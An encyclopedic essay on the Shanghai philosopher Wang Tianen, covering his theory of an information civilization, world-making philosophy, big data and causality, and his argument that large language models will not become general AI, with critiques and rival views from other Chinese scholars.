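# Wang Tianen on information civilization and the risks of general AI

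## Wang Tianen and the idea of an information civilization

Wang Tianen (王天恩, born 1954) is a Chinese philosopher at Shanghai University who writes about information, big data and artificial intelligence. His central idea is that information, which is neither matter nor energy, makes possible a new kind of civilization. He argues that farming and industry rework matter and energy supplied by nature, whereas people who work with information can create things that did not exist before. This contrast is the basis for his views on what philosophy should now do, on systems such as ChatGPT, and on what to expect of human work and the values that people build into algorithms.

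Wang Tianen comes from Lianhua, in Jiangxi province. In the author note to his *信息文明时代的造世哲学* (2020), an article on philosophy in the age of information civilization, he lists his fields as the philosophy of information, information civilization, and the philosophical problems of big data and AI. He treats a basic theory of description, stipulation and paradox as their foundation. Description, in his sense, is an account of what already exists. A stipulation is a norm or assumption, for example about quantity or method, that people set before they describe or build anything. The theory bears fairly directly on AI because someone designing an information system has to lay down stipulations first, whereas someone describing nature can easily overlook the stipulations behind the description.

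When that article came out, Wang belonged to the university's division of social sciences. *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开* (2024), on Marx and Engels's theory of labour, lists him in the philosophy department and the Institute for Intelligent Philosophy and Culture. *劳动价值论发展的人工智能前沿* (Wang and Jiao, 2025), on AI and the labour theory of value, lists him as professor at a centre for the study of Marxism in the intelligent age and chief researcher at the institute. A major project of the National Social Science Fund on digital intelligence and changes in how people produce knowledge funded the 2025 article.

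It is unclear how far back Wang Tianen's publications go. In 2020, he cited papers from 2016 and 2017 published under the name Wang Tiansi (王天思) for two claims that matter to his argument, that civilization is moving from describing to creating and that humans exist in an informational way. A philosopher named Wang Tiansi worked at Shanghai University in 2007 and wrote on description. In *从描述的观点看“膜的新奇世界”*, Wang Tiansi (2007) contrasted quantum theory, which describes the world by quantity, with the brane theory of physics, which describes it by shape. The two names differ by a single, similar-looking character, which suggests that they belong to one man. But neither the 2020 author note nor the 2007 paper connects them, so it is best to cite the papers under the name they were published under.

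### Two senses of "information civilization"

Other writers besides Wang use the term "information civilization". It ordinarily means the stage that computers and networks brought about, after agricultural and industrial civilization. Luo (2015), in *Informational Civilization's Challenge to Philosophy*, used it in roughly this way, for an emerging form of civilization based on information technology.

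Wang accepts that use but thinks another is more basic. He groups agriculture and industry together as matter-energy civilization, because both lived by working on matter and energy, and treats information civilization as its counterpart. This divides human history into two kinds of civilization instead of the usual three stages, with nearly all of it so far belonging to the first kind. He also gives the two uses different foundations. Information technology in general is enough for a new stage, but a counterpart to all of matter-energy civilization requires big data and AI, along with a shift in what people mainly do, from describing what exists to creative construction (创构), which means bringing something new into existence as a whole.

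Others have argued that information civilization breaks completely with industrial civilization. At a conference in Gothenburg in June 2017, Cheng denied that it is either a consequence or an extension of industrial civilization (*The meaning of Information Civilization and Its Contemporary Value*, 2017). Wang addressed the same theme in the same session, in *A Preliminary Investigation to the Information Civilization* (2017), where he defined the new civilization by its contrast with matter and energy. In his 2020 article, he offers an argument for why the break should be so deep.

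### The argument from conservation

The starting point is a remark by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines: "information is information, not matter or energy". Wang calls this the most fundamental thing anyone has said on the subject. His reasoning from there is compressed into a few sentences, and it comes apart into these steps:

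1. Information is neither matter nor energy.
2. Matter and energy obey conservation laws, so people can alter them but cannot make any more of them.
3. Information obeys no such law. All of it comes from creation, in the strong sense of making something out of nothing.
4. People who work with information can therefore create, where people who work with matter and energy can only interpret and, within limits, alter.
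5. Creating is the activity that best fits human nature.
6. So a civilization that rests on information differs from matter-energy civilization in level and in nature.

The objections to this argument, here and below, do not come from any published critic of Wang. First, step 3 does not follow from step 1, because electric charge and momentum are neither matter nor energy, yet both are conserved. Wiener says only what information is not, and Wang does not define it positively in the 2020 article, so the claim that information is not conserved needs separate support.

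The claim even looks false for one notion of information in physics. In the basic equations of physics, the complete state of an isolated system at one moment fixes its state at every earlier and later moment. Someone with unlimited knowledge could in principle work out the words of a burnt letter from its ash, smoke and light. Wang presumably means information in the everyday sense, which a person can read or use. Burning a letter destroys this kind of information, and writing one creates more of it. Step 3 is true on this reading, but readers have to supply the reading themselves.

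A harder problem concerns step 4. A potter who makes a bowl gives a new form to the same amount of clay. A programmer who writes a program puts a new pattern in the memory chips without adding matter or energy to the world. These look like the same kind of act. The website Information Philosopher defines information as, among other things, "the form in all concrete objects", and by that definition potters have been creating information for thousands of years. The difference between altering and creating then separates two ways of looking at any piece of work rather than two ages.

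Wu Kun (邬焜), a philosopher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, reached nearly this conclusion well before Wang's article. He developed his philosophy of information in the 1980s, and Li (2011), in an admiring survey titled *Information Philosophy in China*, credits him with founding the field there. Wu divides existence into matter and information, and treats information as the link between matter and spirit that older philosophy had missed. Like Wang, he starts from the premise that matter can only change its form, while information is not subject to conservation. But he infers that all human production is information production, which must apply to farmers as much as to programmers. He also does not give AI an age of its own. Wu and Zhang (2024), in *智能、人工智能和信息范式的崛起*, count three great paradigms in the history of knowledge, built on substance, on fields and energy, and on information, and they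 class AI as a new phase of the information paradigm. Wu and Wang know of each other's projects, since their articles of 2024 and 2020 carry the same Ministry of Education grant number.

Wang implicitly answers the objection that a potter also creates new things. He grants that people have created things, in an engineer's sense, for almost as long as they have known anything, and that information existed before information technology. He thinks the change came with digital encoding. People could make only individual things from atoms, but with bits they can make a whole layer of world at once, including the rules that hold inside it. A virtual environment does therefore differ from a bowl in scope and control, but this difference doesn't depend on the non-conservation of information. Non-conservation explains why people can make new things at all, but not why this should have become possible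 only with the computer.

### What information costs

Handling information also takes energy and physical objects. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat into the surroundings, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than real machines use. Storing a bit has no comparable minimum, but it requires a physical object that can stay in one of two states, and copying a bit requires a blank one. The supply of blanks is limited, and making a used object blank again means erasing it, which releases heat.

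This does not make information a form of energy. The chemist Xu Guangxian, in *关于化学信息学的探索与思考* (2007), rejected the idea that information and energy can be exchanged for each other, and Landauer's result gives no reason to disagree with him. The heat comes from the work that someone does on the memory, and it is the same whether the bit belonged to a great poem or to noise. So the contrast in steps 2 and 3 still holds, but Landauer's result counts against any picture of an information civilization free from the limits of matter and energy.

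In a 2017 abstract, Wang wrote that information needs matter as its carrier and energy for its communication. *The Philosophical Foundations of Informational Ecology* (2017), written with Jinyun Wang, describes the informational surroundings of intelligent agents as four levels, with a network of matter and energy at the bottom and the flow, production and creation of information above it. *大数据的存在论意蕴* (2022), an article on what big data means for the theory of existence, describes information and matter-energy as joining in one network. Wang's position in 2020 was that matter and energy increasingly serve as carriers, while information plays the leading part.

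This reply is reasonable, since industrial societies still depend on farms and nobody calls them agricultural for that reason. But it changes the claim. "Based on information" now means that information matters most, and Wang gives no measure for checking this. A shortage of carriers can still determine what people create. If electricity or chips limit how much computing a country can do, information at least shares the leading role with them.

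### Sharing, control of matter and human nature

In the 2017 abstract, Wang characterized information civilization as a sharing civilization, one that puts material things to use through information, and the one that best fits human nature.

Wang holds that sharing follows from the nature of information. In the 2020 article, he illustrates this with a saying he attributes, without a reference, to George Bernard Shaw. If two people each have an apple and exchange them, each still has one apple, but if they each have an idea and exchange them, each has two ideas. The abstract connects sharing with the "symmetrization" of public information, which seems to mean the gradual closing of gaps between what different people know.

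Shaw's example shows that people can spread information without giving it up, a property economists call non-rivalry. It does not show that the exchange creates information, even though two ideas seem to have become four. Suppose each idea is a message of ten bits, and knowing one does not help predict the other. Each person holds ten bits before the exchange and twenty after it, but together they hold the same twenty different bits before and after. In the measure that Claude Shannon introduced for communication engineering, a message and its exact copy contain no more information than the message alone: *H*(*A*, *A*) = *H*(*A*).

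Wang's next suggestion is more promising. Exchanging two ideas, he suggests, may yield far more than two shared ideas, perhaps two worlds or a whole series of them, because people stir each other's sensibilities. Wang and Wang likewise made "mutual arousing" the key to the informational environment. The new information here is a third idea that neither person had before. The Shanghai University article *大数据和创构认识论* (2021) defines this kind of creation as making something out of nothing, and Wang uses the same phrase. But the third idea came from two people who already knew a good deal. Wang could argue just as well from the weaker claim that new ideas do not come out of a fixed stock, so one person's gain need not be another's loss.

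Wang Peiqiong (2013), in *意义维度的信息与信息化*, defined information as a signal together with the meaning it bears in communication, and held that the meaning arises through interpretation and varies with context. If that is right, the listener receives the signal and has to produce the meaning. Every exchange then creates a little more than copying would, which supports Wang Tianen's view, but the two people may not end up with the same two ideas, so sharing is less simple than the saying suggests. Sharing also depends on law and money. Copyright, trade secrecy and access fees exist because information is so easy to copy. Wang Tianen's first mark is best read as an account of what information allows, not of how much of it any society will let its members have.

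The control of matter appears in the English abstract as "an enslaving material civilization", an unfortunate phrase. The next sentence explains that human activity increasingly consists of information activities that control material and energy. By 2020 Wang had a more definite mechanism in mind. People can encode an algorithm in matter and energy, so that a calculation leads directly to an operation on things, and he thinks this link already reaches down to atoms and is about to reach the quantum level. A factory in which a design file drives the machine tools fits the description well. Control of matter is probably the easiest of the three marks to defend, because it can be observed and doesn't require creating something out of nothing. It is also the mark that most obviously comes in degrees, since a builder's drawing controls matter too, though less directly.

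### People as informational beings

The third mark, the fit with human nature, depends on Wang's claim that a human being is at bottom an informational entity carried by a living body, and that people's basic way of existing is informational. He cites the 2017 paper signed Wang Tiansi for this, among other points. He adds that human nature lies in human intelligence. If so, people spent most of their history working on matter and energy, which are only loosely related to their nature, and they came to do mainly what suits them only in the information age. Wang wrote in 2017 that history reaches the civilization of human nature only at this point.

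Conservation laws limit what people can do with matter, but Wang thinks the creation of information has given informational beings more room to develop than they ever had before. People are also changed by the worlds they make. He expects the artificial layer of the world, which increasingly consists of information, to determine a growing share of humanity's prospects because it is closer to daily life than nature is. In the 2022 article he described big data as an upgrading of existence, in which people and their world develop together at the level of information. He envisions people eventually remaking their own bodies and merging with artificial agents, so that the assumptions they set in advance could steer human evolution.

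How much of this one accepts depends on what "carrier" means. If a body carried a person as paper carries a poem, it could be replaced without loss, and development could in principle proceed without it. Wang's own remarks suggest that the body is more than a carrier, because it shapes how a person first takes in the world. In the 2020 article he says that human intelligence first grasps a whole through sensory experience, which originates in the biological carrier, while a machine has to get there by Bayesian inference, that is, by updating probabilities as evidence comes in. Wu and Zhang, who also build on information, warn that reducing human intelligence to computation, logic and data cuts out what is most essential in it.

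The body's limits also bear on the promise of unlimited space. Information may have no conservation law, but a person can read or listen to only so much in a day, so more information in the world does not by itself mean more of it in anyone's life. Wang could reply that quantity was never the point and that people develop by creating, however little they consume. That would fit his view of human nature, but it makes development depend on who gets to create, which his argument from conservation does not address.

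## Big data, causality and the philosophy of making worlds

Wang Tianen wrote in 2020 that correlations in big data allow people to construct a world. Big data are collections of digital records so large that only computers can search them for patterns, and a correlation is a pattern in which two things occur together more often than chance would explain. But a correlation describes records that already exist, so it is not obvious how it could help anyone make something new.

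### From predicting to producing

In 2016, *Social Sciences in China* published an article on causality in big data, *大数据中的因果关系及其哲学内涵*, under the name Wang Tiansi. Wang Tianen cites it in his 2020 article only for the move from describing to creating, and does not discuss causality. He probably should have, because a correlation good enough to predict an outcome may be useless for producing it.

In an invented example, an online course has 100,000 students, and half of them take a weekly quiz. The pass rate is 80% among quiz takers and 60% among the others, so 70% pass overall. The staff can use these figures to predict that a new student who takes the quizzes has an 80% chance of passing. They then make the quizzes compulsory so that more students will pass. If the quizzes themselves cause the whole gap, the overall pass rate should rise to 80%.

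But suppose that half of the students are keen, and that keen students pass 90% of the time and the rest 50%, with or without quizzes. Suppose also that three quarters of the quiz takers are keen, against one quarter of the others. These assumptions give the same pass rates of 80% and 60%, and the prediction about the new student is as good as before, but making quizzes compulsory would not raise the pass rate. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" to distinguish making someone take quizzes from seeing that they take them. In his notation, *P*(pass | quiz) is 0.8, while *P*(pass | do(quiz)) is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

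Pearl's "ladder of causation" has three rungs, from bottom to top: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. He used the ladder to criticize AI. Wu Xiaoan and Yu Qinyuan argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that GPT-4 and similar models have refuted his criticism, but that his causal models are still valuable. That seems right for the present case, since the gap between 0.8 and 0.7 is the same whether a person or an AI does the reasoning.

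The staff could not learn which explanation is true from a million more records of the same kind. They could give the quizzes to a random half of the students, or compare students who are equally keen and differ only in whether they take quizzes. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch defends a version of the second approach for big data, which he calls variational induction. On this view, a circumstance makes a causal difference if a change in it goes with a change in the outcome while everything else relevant stays fixed. Galli (2023) raised objections to this in *Causal Inference from Big Data?*, and Pietsch has answered her in *Big Data and Causation*. Whoever is right, the inference depends on everything else relevant staying fixed, which a large data set does not guarantee. Canali and Ratti, in *Between quantity and quality*, note that philosophers of data have mostly rejected the naive ideas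 that started the debate but still disagree about how much it helps to have more data.

Big data is also limited as a guide to creating new things. Zhang Qingxiong (2018) points out in *大数据时代社会科学方法论探讨* that predictions from even the largest database rely on the past, while the future is open. He adds that people do not know how to apply a correlation until a theory gives it a meaning. Correlations can suggest what to build, but old records reveal less about a new thing the more it differs from what existed before. Correlations are therefore weakest for the radical novelty that Wang Tianen cares about.

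The course staff could also rule that anyone who completes ten quizzes passes. Completing ten quizzes would then guarantee a pass because the staff had made the rule, and they would need no data to establish the connection. This comes closest to what Wang means by creating, though it does not follow that anyone has learned more.

### What creative construction adds to invention

Something counts as creative construction, or "creatruction" in the English abstract of *Big Data and Creatructive Epistemology* (2021), only if it comes from nothing and people bring it about as a whole.

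A river illustrates these contrasts. A surveyor who maps it describes it, and an engineer who dams it alters it. The inventor of the water wheel made something new, but the wheel works only because of how water already falls and pushes. The designers of a virtual landscape set the laws as well as making the object, so they can have water run uphill. Wang regards this ability to set laws as a sign that world-making has fully arrived, along with the creation of whole environments and of human-like intelligence, his term for artificial intelligence of the human kind.

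Wang does not keep the boundary between invention and creative construction sharp, though. He writes that world-making is making things as wholes, and that the more whole the making, the more it has the character of making a world. On that wording, invention and creative construction lie on one scale, with the water wheel lower down than the virtual river. The river's designers also started from things that already existed, since they had seen rivers and had a programming language.

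Wang sees an omen in the French word for computer, *ordinateur*. In the 1950s IBM wanted a French name for its machines, and Jacques Perret proposed an old church word for a quality of God, which Wang renders as "world-making God". But the word literally means one who puts things in order. That supports the idea of a maker who gives form to existing material, and Wang's creator is supposed to do more than that.

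### Two worlds and two kinds of philosophy

Wang calls the naturally evolved world the primary world and the layer people create on top of it the secondary world. The secondary world includes artificial intelligence and whatever comes of merging people with machines. World-explaining philosophy reflects on a world already given, while world-making philosophy reflects on the creation of the secondary world.

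He presents this as an extension of Marx, who wrote in 1845 that philosophers had only interpreted the world in various ways, while the point was to change it. Wang adds creating a world to interpreting and changing one, and he thinks information technology has brought out a logic already present in Marx's remark. The extension is less smooth than he suggests, because Marx wanted philosophy to help change the conditions in which people lived. Building a virtual city doesn't change rents or wages, and it may even make them easier to put up with. Wang could answer that people increasingly live and work in the secondary world, so creating it changes their conditions, but he would then have to show this case by case.

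Wang describes the new philosophy and the old one as mirror images that together make philosophy more complete, and he does not want the new one to replace the old. He finds the two halves in the Chinese translations of "ontology". He assigns 本体论, the study of what underlies things, to the primary world, and 存在论, the study of existence, to the secondary world, though he thinks the second term is broad enough to cover both. In his 2022 article on big data, Wang connects the change from one term to the other with a change from entities to relations. This fits digital things quite well. For example, a coin in an online game contains no metal and is a coin because of its place among accounts, prices and rules.

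### Wholes, parts and Bayes

According to Wang, people who describe the world work mainly from parts to whole, while people who create one must work from whole to parts. A botanist, for example, can collect plants for years before proposing a classification, but the designers of a payment system must decide who may pay whom before they can write any part of it. Wang acknowledges that description also starts from a rough idea of the whole, usually without anyone noticing, and he expects the two directions to form a loop.

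Bayesian reasoning matters to him because it seems to give a machine a whole to start from. The rule behind it is Bayes's theorem:

*P*(model | data) = *P*(data | model) × *P*(model) / *P*(data)

Wang relies on a passage by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who describes learning as another use of Bayes' rule, with an entire model as the hypothesis. For example, a coin might be fair under one model and land heads 90% of the time under another. If the two models start out equally probable, three heads in a row raise the probability of the biased model from 50% to about 85%. If the biased model starts at 1%, the same three heads raise it only to about 6%. The reasoner does begin with complete models and move down to particular tosses, and the result depends a good deal on probabilities that someone set in advance.

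The example also shows that the theorem only moves probability among the models on the list and can't add a new one. Somebody has to think of the biased coin first. Bayesian reasoning is therefore a method for choosing among descriptions, and Wang's cautious phrase, that it has the nature of world-making philosophy "to some degree", is about as much as he can claim. His forecast that the Bayesian school would become ever more important in AI has not held up especially well. The developers of today's leading models train neural networks by making many small adjustments to their weights, usually without computing probabilities for rival models as wholes. They often find out what a system can do only after training it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a creator needs a clear picture of the whole first.

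### Algorithms as practice

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Robin Hill, a philosopher of computing at the University of Wyoming, has said that an algorithm has to do something rather than be something. Wang largely agrees, but adds that an algorithm also is something, and that what it is and what it does are the same. A law of physics describes a regularity, such as the orbits of the planets, that would exist even if nobody had written the law down, whereas an algorithm produces a regularity when a machine runs it. This is why Wang calls algorithms practice in the form of a procedure, or practice that people have compressed and stored.

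Wang is right that a running algorithm differs in kind from a statement about the world, as a virtual world with gravity shows. If its designers want things to fall with an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, about a third of the Earth's, then by the school formula ½*gt*² a stone should fall 1.5 metres in the first second. The program, however, works in steps of a sixtieth of a second, and at each step it first increases the stone's speed and then moves the stone at the new speed. Over sixty steps, the stone falls 1.525 metres. The second figure is surely the law of this world, because that is how far stones fall there. The designers' formula only describes that world, and does so slightly inaccurately.

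It is less clear that this confirms Marx's view of practice, as Wang believes. Marx held that people must prove the truth of their thinking in practice, but practice can prove something only if it can also go wrong, as when a bridge built on bad theory falls down. Gravity in the virtual world cannot fail in this way, since whatever the program does is correct for that world. Wang partly recognizes this when he says that people who adapt to a given world get a hard lesson when their ideals go too far, whereas in world-making the ideal and the real come together. If they do, practice no longer tests people's thinking until the same program controls something physical, such as a crane.

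At the start of his article, Wang mentions a program that became a Go champion without studying human games, and it fits the same pattern. People invented the rules of Go, and those rules completely define what counts as a move and a win, so a machine can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself. There is no comparable set of rules for raising a child or running a hospital.

### Why stipulations come to the surface

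The virtual world also shows why Wang thinks people can overlook their stipulations when they describe a world but not when they create one. A physicist who times a falling stone has chosen units and decided to ignore air resistance, but the result looks as if it came from nature alone. The designer of a virtual world can't overlook such choices, because nothing falls there until the designer enters a value for gravity.

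Stipulations also matter more in creation. A physicist who wrongly ignores the air will soon notice the mistake by watching a feather fall, but if a designer leaves air out of a virtual world, feathers there drop like stones and nothing in that world contradicts the choice. So Wang says that stipulations in world-making bear on existence itself. He thinks this makes an ethics of world-making urgent, an idea he takes from the philosopher Zhai Zhenming.

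Still, the people who create a world and set its rules do not know in advance much of what will happen in it. The designers of an online game may decide how often a rare sword appears, but its price depends on what players will pay. If prices collapse, the designers have to gather data and look for causes, as an economist would.

### Is the digital layer really a world?

A virtual world exists only as long as physical machines run it, but it could still be a world in the literal sense, just as living things are real even though they depend on chemistry. In any case, Wang speaks mostly of a new layer of the world, which he grounds in the primary world.

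A better test is whether the layer has its own things and rules that people can be mistaken about. The virtual landscape passes, because a visitor who expects a stone to fall there as it does on Earth will be wrong about something in the landscape, whatever is happening in the chips. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further and holds that virtual objects are real digital objects. But the virtual world is shallow. A botanist can keep asking about a real tree indefinitely, down to its cells and molecules. If the designers of a virtual tree gave it only a surface, there is no fact about what its wood is like inside.

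So "world" can be literal here if it means a layer with its own things and rules, but money and law also fit that definition. Thousands of years before computers, people made up debts, marriages and companies, which have real effects and which people often get wrong. Computers add enforcement, since a player can't break a game's gravity without changing the program, whereas a citizen can break a law and take the consequences. That important difference gives designers an unusual kind of power, but it doesn't make the secondary world as new as Wang needs it to be.

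### Fact and value

The boldest claim in the 2020 article is that fact and value cannot be told apart. Wang argues that whoever makes a world has to stipulate how it will be, and these stipulations express what the makers care about. Values therefore, in his image, grow inside the facts of the created world from the start. He then extends the claim to philosophy as a whole, which he says was always a unity of fact and value that creation merely makes visible.

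The virtual world can test the first half of this claim. Suppose its designers start one group of characters with 50 coins and another with 100, perhaps out of prejudice or perhaps to give experienced players a harder game. Either way, the fact comes from the designers' values. Yet a player who finds the rule unfair and one who finds it fair can both read the number 50 off the screen. They agree on the fact but disagree about its value, which they could not do if the two were inseparable. The designers' values explain why the fact exists, but that does not make the fact partly a value.

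Even if creation did fuse fact and value, the general conclusion would need another argument, because nobody chose the mass of the electron. Wang's best reply is that description also involves stipulation. To measure unemployment, for example, statisticians must decide whether to count people who have given up looking for work, and their decision partly reflects what they think the figure is for. This is a good reason to deny that descriptions of social facts are ever free of values. But once the statisticians have fixed the definition, their political hopes do not determine whether the rate is 4% or 6%.

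Zhang's position is more modest. He warns that if social scientists become absorbed in prediction and control, and forget the values in social theory and its guidance for life, people may come to be treated wholly as things. Researchers can heed this warning by keeping values in view while they work with facts, without merging the two. This also leaves room for the player who objects to the 50 coins, who needs to say what the rule does before saying what is wrong with it.

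## Large language models and the question of general AI

Wang published his article on world-making philosophy two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he has since written a good deal about language models. He thinks highly of them and believes they draw human and machine intelligence together, but he also believes they will never become general AI, however many uses people find for them. General AI usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

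### How human context gets into a model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Wang attributes its success to what he calls human context (人类语境), the human setting that gives language its meaning. People wrote the text for one another about their shared lives, so a model trained on it learns that context along with the words.

Yuan (2025), a linguist who disagrees with Wang about general AI, gives the example of a Chinese sentence in which eight men "sit on a table" in *ChatGPT等语言大模型到底做对了什么*. Readers know that the men are on stools around it. In another sentence, a man sits on the table itself, and the writer criticizes him for this because there was a bench. The grammar does not distinguish the two scenes. Yuan picked 33 sentences from 500 containing the word for "table". From these 33 alone, a reader could learn that tables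 have legs and drawers, that people eat and play table tennis on them, and that someone who hits his head on one gets a lump.

Yuan already knew about tables when he chose his sentences, so they show that the text contains the knowledge but not that a network can extract it. As evidence that it can, he cites a puzzle that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave to GPT-4. The rooms of a house are blue, white or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 answered that only the blue rooms need painting. Wang is therefore probably right that models acquire something like human context, though the term covers both general knowledge and a user's particular situation. Models learn a lot about tables in general from their data, but they have information about the particular table in front of a user only if the user describes it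 or shows them a picture.

Wang extends the account to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He says that big data now includes world scenarios (世界情境) as well as human context, and that AI has moved from natural language to language in a broader sense. The comparison with language is fairly literal, because Sora's developers cut videos into small patches, which the model handles much as a language model handles words. Videos also contain regularities that people rarely write down, such as how a curtain moves. But they are still records of what happened in front of a camera. A model trained only on videos has observations but no experiments, like the course staff when they had only quiz records.

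### Soft fusion

Human context entering AI is half of a two-way process that Wang (2024), in *ChatGPT开启人机软融合智慧教育时代*, calls soft fusion (软融合). In the other half, AI enters human intelligence through conversation. "Soft" presumably distinguishes this from joining people to machines physically, for instance with implants. Wang thinks the two halves form a cycle in which people and machines evolve together, and he divides its effect on education into three stages:

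1. Developers bring human context into the model through big data, which gives education the kind of language model it needs.
2. The model's learning from context grows stronger, which prepares the way for this kind of education to spread through society.
3. The contexts of person and machine merge and evolve as they interact, and it becomes possible for people in general to educate themselves.

Suppose a pupil asks a model why half of a third is a sixth. The model explains it with a cake, as thousands of teachers have done in its training data. The pupil says the cake doesn't help, so the model uses a football pitch instead, and from then on she pictures fractions as strips of grass. Human context reached the model through the teachers' explanations, and the model has in turn affected how the pupil thinks.

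The cycle is still incomplete when the pupil closes the chat, because the conversation has changed her but not the model's weights, the numbers that store its learning. Developers complete the cycle only if they later train a model on such conversations, or on text that people wrote with a model's help. Machines wrote part of that text, so it may contain less human context than the text the first models learned from. The Fudan University philosopher Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, thinks AI can evolve on synthetic data but takes seriously the theory that models trained this way eventually collapse. Self-education is also only a possibility, because a pupil who has the model do her homework has hardly fused with it.

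### The argument about generality

Wang's case against expecting general AI from such systems is in *数字智能的通用迷思* (2025), or "The General Myth of Digital Intelligence". Digital intelligence is his term for AI that works through statistical models of big data, and ChatGPT and Sora are his main examples. Wang argues roughly as follows:

1. Digital intelligence takes in human context and world scenarios through big data.
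2. Within the range of its data it can therefore outdo individual people, and its generality (通用性), or breadth of use, has grown as never before.
3. Generality and generalization (通用化), which is AI's becoming general AI, are incommensurable concepts.
4. So generality will not turn into generalization, even if people add to it without limit.
5. General AI would take a fundamental change from one paradigm to another.

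The "myth" is the whole dispute over whether generative AI is on its way to general AI or has already reached it. Wang thinks people get caught up in this dispute because generality has become so great that they mistake it for something else. The English abstract creates a separate confusion by also using "generalization" for 泛化, a model's ability to handle cases that were not in its training data. Wang accepts that digital intelligence has this ability to an extraordinary degree.

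The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, because no unit of length goes into both a whole number of times, yet two sides laid end to end are longer than the diagonal. Wang needs a bigger difference, like that between length and area, since no amount of length adds up to an area. His talk of paradigms suggests he is thinking of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who called successive scientific frameworks incommensurable because their terms do not translate cleanly into each other. But Kuhn also held that ordinary work within an old framework turns up the anomalies that lead scientists to a new one.

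More generally, step 3 is a claim about concepts, while step 4 is a prediction. Temperature and gas are different concepts, but heating water long enough still produces steam. Wang may be right that AI is not like water in this respect, but he can't establish it by distinguishing two concepts.

### What general AI would have to add

In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, Yan Hongxiu (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "general" in general AI. One is freedom from the limits of a particular field, and the other is likeness to human intelligence, which Yan thinks requires treating human biology as a whole too. Wang's generality is clearly the first, but his generalization involves more than breadth and seems nearer to the second. His other articles contain some clues about what it involves. Wang and Jiao associate general AI with putting human creativity itself into a thing, not just making things creatively.

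The abstract of the 2025 article does not name the two paradigms, but two articles from 2024 suggest candidates. In *人工智能研究进路及其整合的通用智能机制启示*, Wang looks for a general mechanism of intelligence by integrating three traditions of AI research: symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules; connectionist AI, which uses neural networks; and behaviourist AI, in which machines learn by acting. He considers a two-way cycle between interpretation and explanation the key to this mechanism. If the new paradigm is an integration of this sort, it may already have begun, because a language model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it based on the result combines a neural network with symbols and action.

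The other candidate would be much harder to reach. In *人工智能算法的信息存在论意蕴*, Wang defines information as a relation of receptivity (感受性关系), a positive definition that his 2020 article lacked. On this definition, information presumably requires something able to receive it, as an eye receives light. In 2025 he placed digital intelligence at the level of information *encoding*. Together, these remarks suggest that ChatGPT works on the encoded traces of what people have taken in, and that general AI would have to take things in for itself. Wang does not draw this conclusion explicitly, but it would explain why he thinks more data cannot help.

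### The case for a road from language models

Duan Weiwen (2024), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the opposite view in *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建*. He holds that language models have opened the road to general AI, which is becoming a goal people can steadily approach. He reasons that the models reflect the structure of the world and give insight into human behaviour, and that their exchanges with people make them both a mirror of human intelligence and a synthetic intelligence built from human data. He would rather ask how people can reshape their own intelligence than worry whether AI will harm them.

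Wang could accept most of Duan's reasons and still deny that large language models are a route to general AI. On this view, a model reflects intelligence as a mirror reflects a room, and improving the reflection does not bring it closer to being the real thing. Duan would have to answer that intelligence is different, because a good enough imitation of solving a problem solves it. That is surely correct for many tasks. A valid proof, for example, establishes its theorem even if the model that produced it was imitating mathematicians.

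Yuan argues in more detail and against different opponents. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that language models have no proper model of the world and so cannot lead to general AI. He has welcomed work by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who found that the brain's language network is mostly inactive while people reason, and that some people with severe language loss still think well. Yuan accepts these findings but denies that they settle the matter. He argues that even if language is only a means of communication, people have used it to communicate their knowledge of the world, and a machine can acquire that knowledge from their texts. This seems right, because a machine need not reason the way people do. Yuan admits that the resulting model of the world is only approximate, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and that people know many things they never put into words.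 He therefore recommends training on video as well, the development Wang saw in Sora.

Wang and Yuan agree about how language models work and about what comes next, but they disagree about cases like hunger. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy pointed out that a model that produces the words "I am hungry" has no body and is not reporting anything. Yuan largely agrees, but adds that a model can learn from text that hunger makes the stomach rumble, that people can forget it for a while, and that those without money suffer from it. He compares the model to someone blind from birth who learns in conversation that grass is green. This kind of knowledge may be enough if general AI only has to judge and act well, but if it has to be receptive in Wang's sense, Yuan's comparison shows what the model lacks.

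### Human-like intelligence and the upgrade of existence

Wang expects world-makers to create, among other things, human-like intelligence (类人智能). In his 2020 article, he recalled that in the Bible God makes the world and adds human beings as the finishing touch, and he remarked that people now seem to be making a world and a "god" as well. However, he denies that extending ChatGPT will produce human-like intelligence.

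This explains how he can be sceptical about general AI and still give AI ontological significance, meaning that it changes what exists and how. He calls this change an "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级). According to Yang, Wang adopted the phrase from the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, for whom an invention upgrades existence if it opens up a new kind of life and defines a new possible world. Wang had applied it to big data by 2022, when he wrote of existence extending from the world of matter and energy into a world of data. An upgrade in this sense doesn't require general AI. Writing isn't intelligent, but it was probably an upgrade by Zhao's definition too.

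Yang is closer to Wang than Duan or Yuan is, since he also denies that AI develops in a single progression from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence. He identifies three breaks. The technological break comes when AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent, the philosophical break when superintelligent systems become knowers in their own right, and the ontological break when they put human existence in question. He calls this last break a "leap of existence" because he thinks "upgrade" wrongly suggests continuity. He models the idea on Kierkegaard's leap of faith. People trust today's AI conditionally, but they may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. This may describe a predicament people could face, but it gives them no reason to trust a superintelligence.

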